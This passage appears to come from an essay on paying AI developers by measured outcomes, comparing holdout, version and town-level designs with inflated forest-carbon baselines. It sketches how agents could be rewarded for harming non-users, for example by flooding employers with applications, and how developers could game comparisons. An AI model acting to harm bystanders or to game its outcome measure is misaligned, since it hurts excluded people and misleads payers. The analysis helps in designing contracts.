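Researchers have used all four comparisons to measure effects, and Medicare bases payments partly on a forecast. The incentives described below for AI developers follow from the formulas, not from the results of actual contracts.

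### How a holdout can reward harm to non-users

A developer with N users and a contract based on a holdout receives:

s × N × [Y(1,p) − Y(0,p)]

Lowering the non-users' average by one point raises this payment as much as raising the users' average by one point. When non-users are scarce, lowering their average is much easier. Suppose one developer serves 900 of 1,000 job applicants. If one of the 100 non-users loses a job, the non-users' employment rate falls by 1 percentage point. The measured gain for each of the 900 users rises by the same amount, so the developer receives credit for nine extra jobs, compared with one for finding a user a new job.

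If p is the share of applicants who use AI, the developer gets credit for p ÷ (1 − p) jobs each time a non-user loses one. That is one job when half of applicants use AI, nine at 90% and 99 at 99%. The incentive to harm non-users is therefore strongest when almost everyone uses AI.

An agent might respond by sending hundreds of applications for every vacancy, until employers stop reading those that people write themselves. A developer might persuade employers to accept applications only from agents. Either could help users while excluding everyone else.

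Competition between developers weakens this incentive to harm non-users. If ten developers each serve 90 of the 900 users, each receives credit for only 0.9 of a job when a non-user loses one. An agent copy rewarded only for its own user's improvement would gain almost nothing by deliberately harming non-users. But the copies could still harm non-users collectively by competing for the same jobs, and the contract would reward every copy. In the job-applicant example, the contract pays for a gain of 17.2 percentage points per user, although users are only 1.7 points better off than if nobody had AI.

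A payer could correct this by counting the harm to non-users. The average effect on the whole population, users and non-users together, is:

p × [Y(1,p) − Y(0,p)] + [Y(0,p) − Y(0,0)]

In the job-applicant example, this is 0.9 × 17.2 − 15.5, or zero, so the developer would earn nothing for moving jobs from one applicant to another. An equal harm would also reduce the payment by the same amount whether it fell on a user or a non-user. But the payer would need an estimate of Y(0,0), which a holdout can't provide. A forecast could provide one, but that would replace a predictable bias with a large random error.

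### Paying for improvement over an older version

If nobody will go without AI, researchers can still randomly assign people to different versions of it, as METR did with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6. The older version then serves as a reference agent.

Suppose welfare is 100 without AI, 90 with version one and 92 with version two. A trial comparing the two versions finds a gain of 2, and the developer of version two receives a payment for it. Its users are still 8 points worse off than they would be without AI. A loss common to both versions cancels out when researchers subtract one result from the other, so even a very large trial can't detect it. Such a loss might occur because people stop practising skills, or because employers stop trusting written applications.

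If each new version adds another 2 points, version six brings welfare back to 100. By then the developer has earned payments for five improvements, although its users have only returned to the level they would have had without AI. A developer could profit by releasing a poor first version and charging for the fixes.

The payer could choose the reference agent, perhaps a rival's model or one whose files are public, so that the developer can't make it worse. Even an unchanged agent may become less useful as the world changes. If a booking website changes its layout and the old agent stops working on it, the new agent gets credit for the difference. Someone has to decide how much to maintain the old agent, and that decision affects the payment.

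Users of a new version can also gain at the expense of people using the old one. Suppose there are jobs for half of all applicants, half of the applicants use each version, and version-two users are 1.2 times as likely to find work as version-one users. Then 54.5% of version-two users and 45.5% of version-one users get jobs. The contract pays for a gain of 9 points, even though no additional person has found work.

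A payer could establish a no-AI baseline by testing version one against no AI while there are still enough non-users. If version one lowers welfare by 10 points in that trial, and version two does 2 points better than version one in a later trial, the estimated effect of version two relative to no AI is −8 points. This estimate relies on the constancy assumption from the HIV trials, which here means that version one still lowers welfare by 10 points at the time of the later trial. That may not hold as life without AI changes. The first trial would also measure only the individual effect, unless it included whole towns without AI.

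### Whole towns without the service

A payer could base an agent's payment on the difference in residents' average outcomes between towns that have the service and towns that don't. The averages would include non-users, so the agent would earn nothing by helping a user get a job that would otherwise go to someone in the same town. It could still be paid for helping users win remote jobs from people in the comparison towns, which would raise one average and lower the other.

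Payments based on a few towns would also vary a lot by chance. Suppose ten towns have the service, ten don't, and town averages differ for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between the two groups then has a standard error of 3 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 1.3 points. If the true effect is 2 points, the measured effect will usually lie between −0.6 and 4.6. Surveying more people in each town would not help, because the variation is between towns.

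This design would mostly suit new services that a developer can introduce town by town, and it would measure only what those services add to the AI that people already have.

### Who should calculate the baseline

When there is no holdout, someone has to model the baseline, and forest-carbon credits show what can happen if the seller models it. REDD+ projects protect tropical forests and sell credits, each representing one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere. The number of credits depends on how much forest the area would have lost without the project, minus what it did lose. Because this baseline measures damage instead of welfare, setting it too high produces too many credits.

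In the first generation of projects, operators chose a reference area, used its past deforestation to predict how much forest their own area would lose without the project, and had auditors check the prediction. In 2020, West, Börner and colleagues, in *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon*, tested the baselines of 12 such projects. For each project, they built a synthetic control, a weighted combination of unprotected properties that had lost forest at a similar rate before the project began, and used its later losses as the baseline.

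Only one project clearly lost less forest than its synthetic control. Brazil had reduced deforestation across the region after 2004, so projects with baselines that continued earlier trends got credit for the government's success.

*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test in six other countries, which had no comparable national fall in deforestation, and still found that most baselines were too high. It suggests that operators forecast badly, that baselines stayed fixed for ten years while conditions changed, and that some operators may have inflated the baselines to sell more credits. Inside Climate News' *Carbon Offsets to Reduce Deforestation Are Significantly Overestimating Their Impact* reports that the published version found that 5.4 million of 89 million expected credits, or 6.1%, represented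 real reductions.

Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) objected to these comparisons in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*. They pointed to a rainforest project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo for which three of the four control areas were in savanna. None of the four was in a logging concession, although the project existed to stop logging in one. When they removed one step in selecting controls, a Colombian project that had appeared to save 7,000 hectares of forest instead appeared to have lost 2,500 hectares more than its control.

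They also argue that errors in the satellite data shrink every project's measured effect. If satellites detect a share D of real deforestation and wrongly report a share F of intact forest as lost, then:

measured difference = true difference × (D − F)

For wet tropical forests, the data's creators estimate that D is 83% and F is 0.2%, which makes the measured effect 17% too small. For drier parts of Africa, another study puts D at 19% and F at 8%, which makes the measured effect 89% too small. If a survey often misclassified people as healthy or unhealthy, an AI agent's measured benefit would be too small for the same reason.

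Finally, Mitchard and colleagues say the 6.1% compares real reductions with the credits operators expected to issue, not with the smaller number they issued. Correcting this and another calculation raises the figure to 9.8%. The critics have interests of their own through Verra, which runs the largest certification scheme for these projects. Several work for Space Intelligence, which Verra has chosen as a data provider, and another belongs to a Verra advisory group.

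Later research supports the critics' view that many projects protected forests, but not their defence of the baselines. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations covering 44 projects. In 36 of the projects, deforestation was lower than in the comparison areas, though the difference was often not statistically significant. In total, the projects' certified reductions were 10.7 times as large as the independent estimates (confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). This comparison used the reductions Verra certified, whereas Verra had complained that earlier ones used operators' forecasts.

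The operators' choice of reference areas explains part of the gap. Swinfield and colleagues found maps for 17 projects. The reference areas were generally easier to reach and less forested than the land the projects protected, so people were more likely to clear them.

The satellite data are a less likely explanation. In 36 project areas, independent satellite data showed a median forest loss of 0.26% a year, while the operators' own data showed 0.17%. If the independent data missed a lot of deforestation, they should have shown less of it than the operators' data. This only partly answers Mitchard and colleagues, because the researchers could not make the same check in reference areas, and the 2023 study by West and colleagues used different satellite data. West is also one of the researchers behind the new analysis.

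Another defence is that operators know about local threats that outside researchers miss. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, calculated how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to explain the excess claims. The 23 projects with certified figures together claimed 3.9 times the estimated reduction, although five claimed less than their estimated reduction. A hidden factor as important as travel time to the nearest city, the strongest factor they measured, would still leave 13 projects with excessive claims, and one three times as strong would leave six.

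### Independent baselines and a limit on total payments

In November 2023, Verra introduced rules under which operators no longer do the calculation. Outside companies estimate expected deforestation for a whole country or province, and Verra divides that estimate among projects according to each area's risk. The projects together cannot receive credit for more than the total reduction calculated for that country or province.

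The outside company that calculates the baseline may not be fully independent. *VM0048/REDD analysis pt. 2*, from the carbon credit rating firm Calyx Global, warned that the company could itself develop projects in the same area. The calculation can also become outdated, since each regional baseline lasts six years. In the firm's *A corporate guide to evaluating carbon projects at the earliest stages*, a project that starts in 2023 uses a baseline from 2020 for its first six years.

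It is too early to know whether the new rules solve the problem. In April 2026, the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* reported long delays in introducing the new methods. Swinfield and colleagues think independent assessment is essential but not enough, because an independent forecast can also be wrong. They want certifiers to issue credits only after checking what happened in comparable unprotected areas.

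Checking afterwards also has drawbacks. An operator can't know in advance how many credits a given reduction in deforestation will earn, as West and colleagues noted in their Brazilian study. Their 2023 study adds that someone could deliberately damage the comparison areas to make a project look better, and that a long project may outlast every suitable comparison area. A contract for AI agents based on a holdout would face the same two problems.

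An AI developer that chose its own comparison group or forecasting method would have the same opportunity as the forest operators to inflate its results. The payer could leave that choice to an organisation that earns nothing from a larger payment, and have it publish the method before the results are known.

A limit on total payments could also help with AI agents by stopping several developers from each claiming the whole salary when their agents help the same person find a job. But setting the limit requires estimating AI's total effect on the market, and therefore the society-wide baseline.

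Verra's rules also lower a baseline when it is too uncertain, which reduces the number of credits. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to raise the baseline. If the baseline's margin of error were $100 a month, the payer could add $100 to avoid overpaying, but the developer would then have a reason to turn away everyone who would gain less than that.
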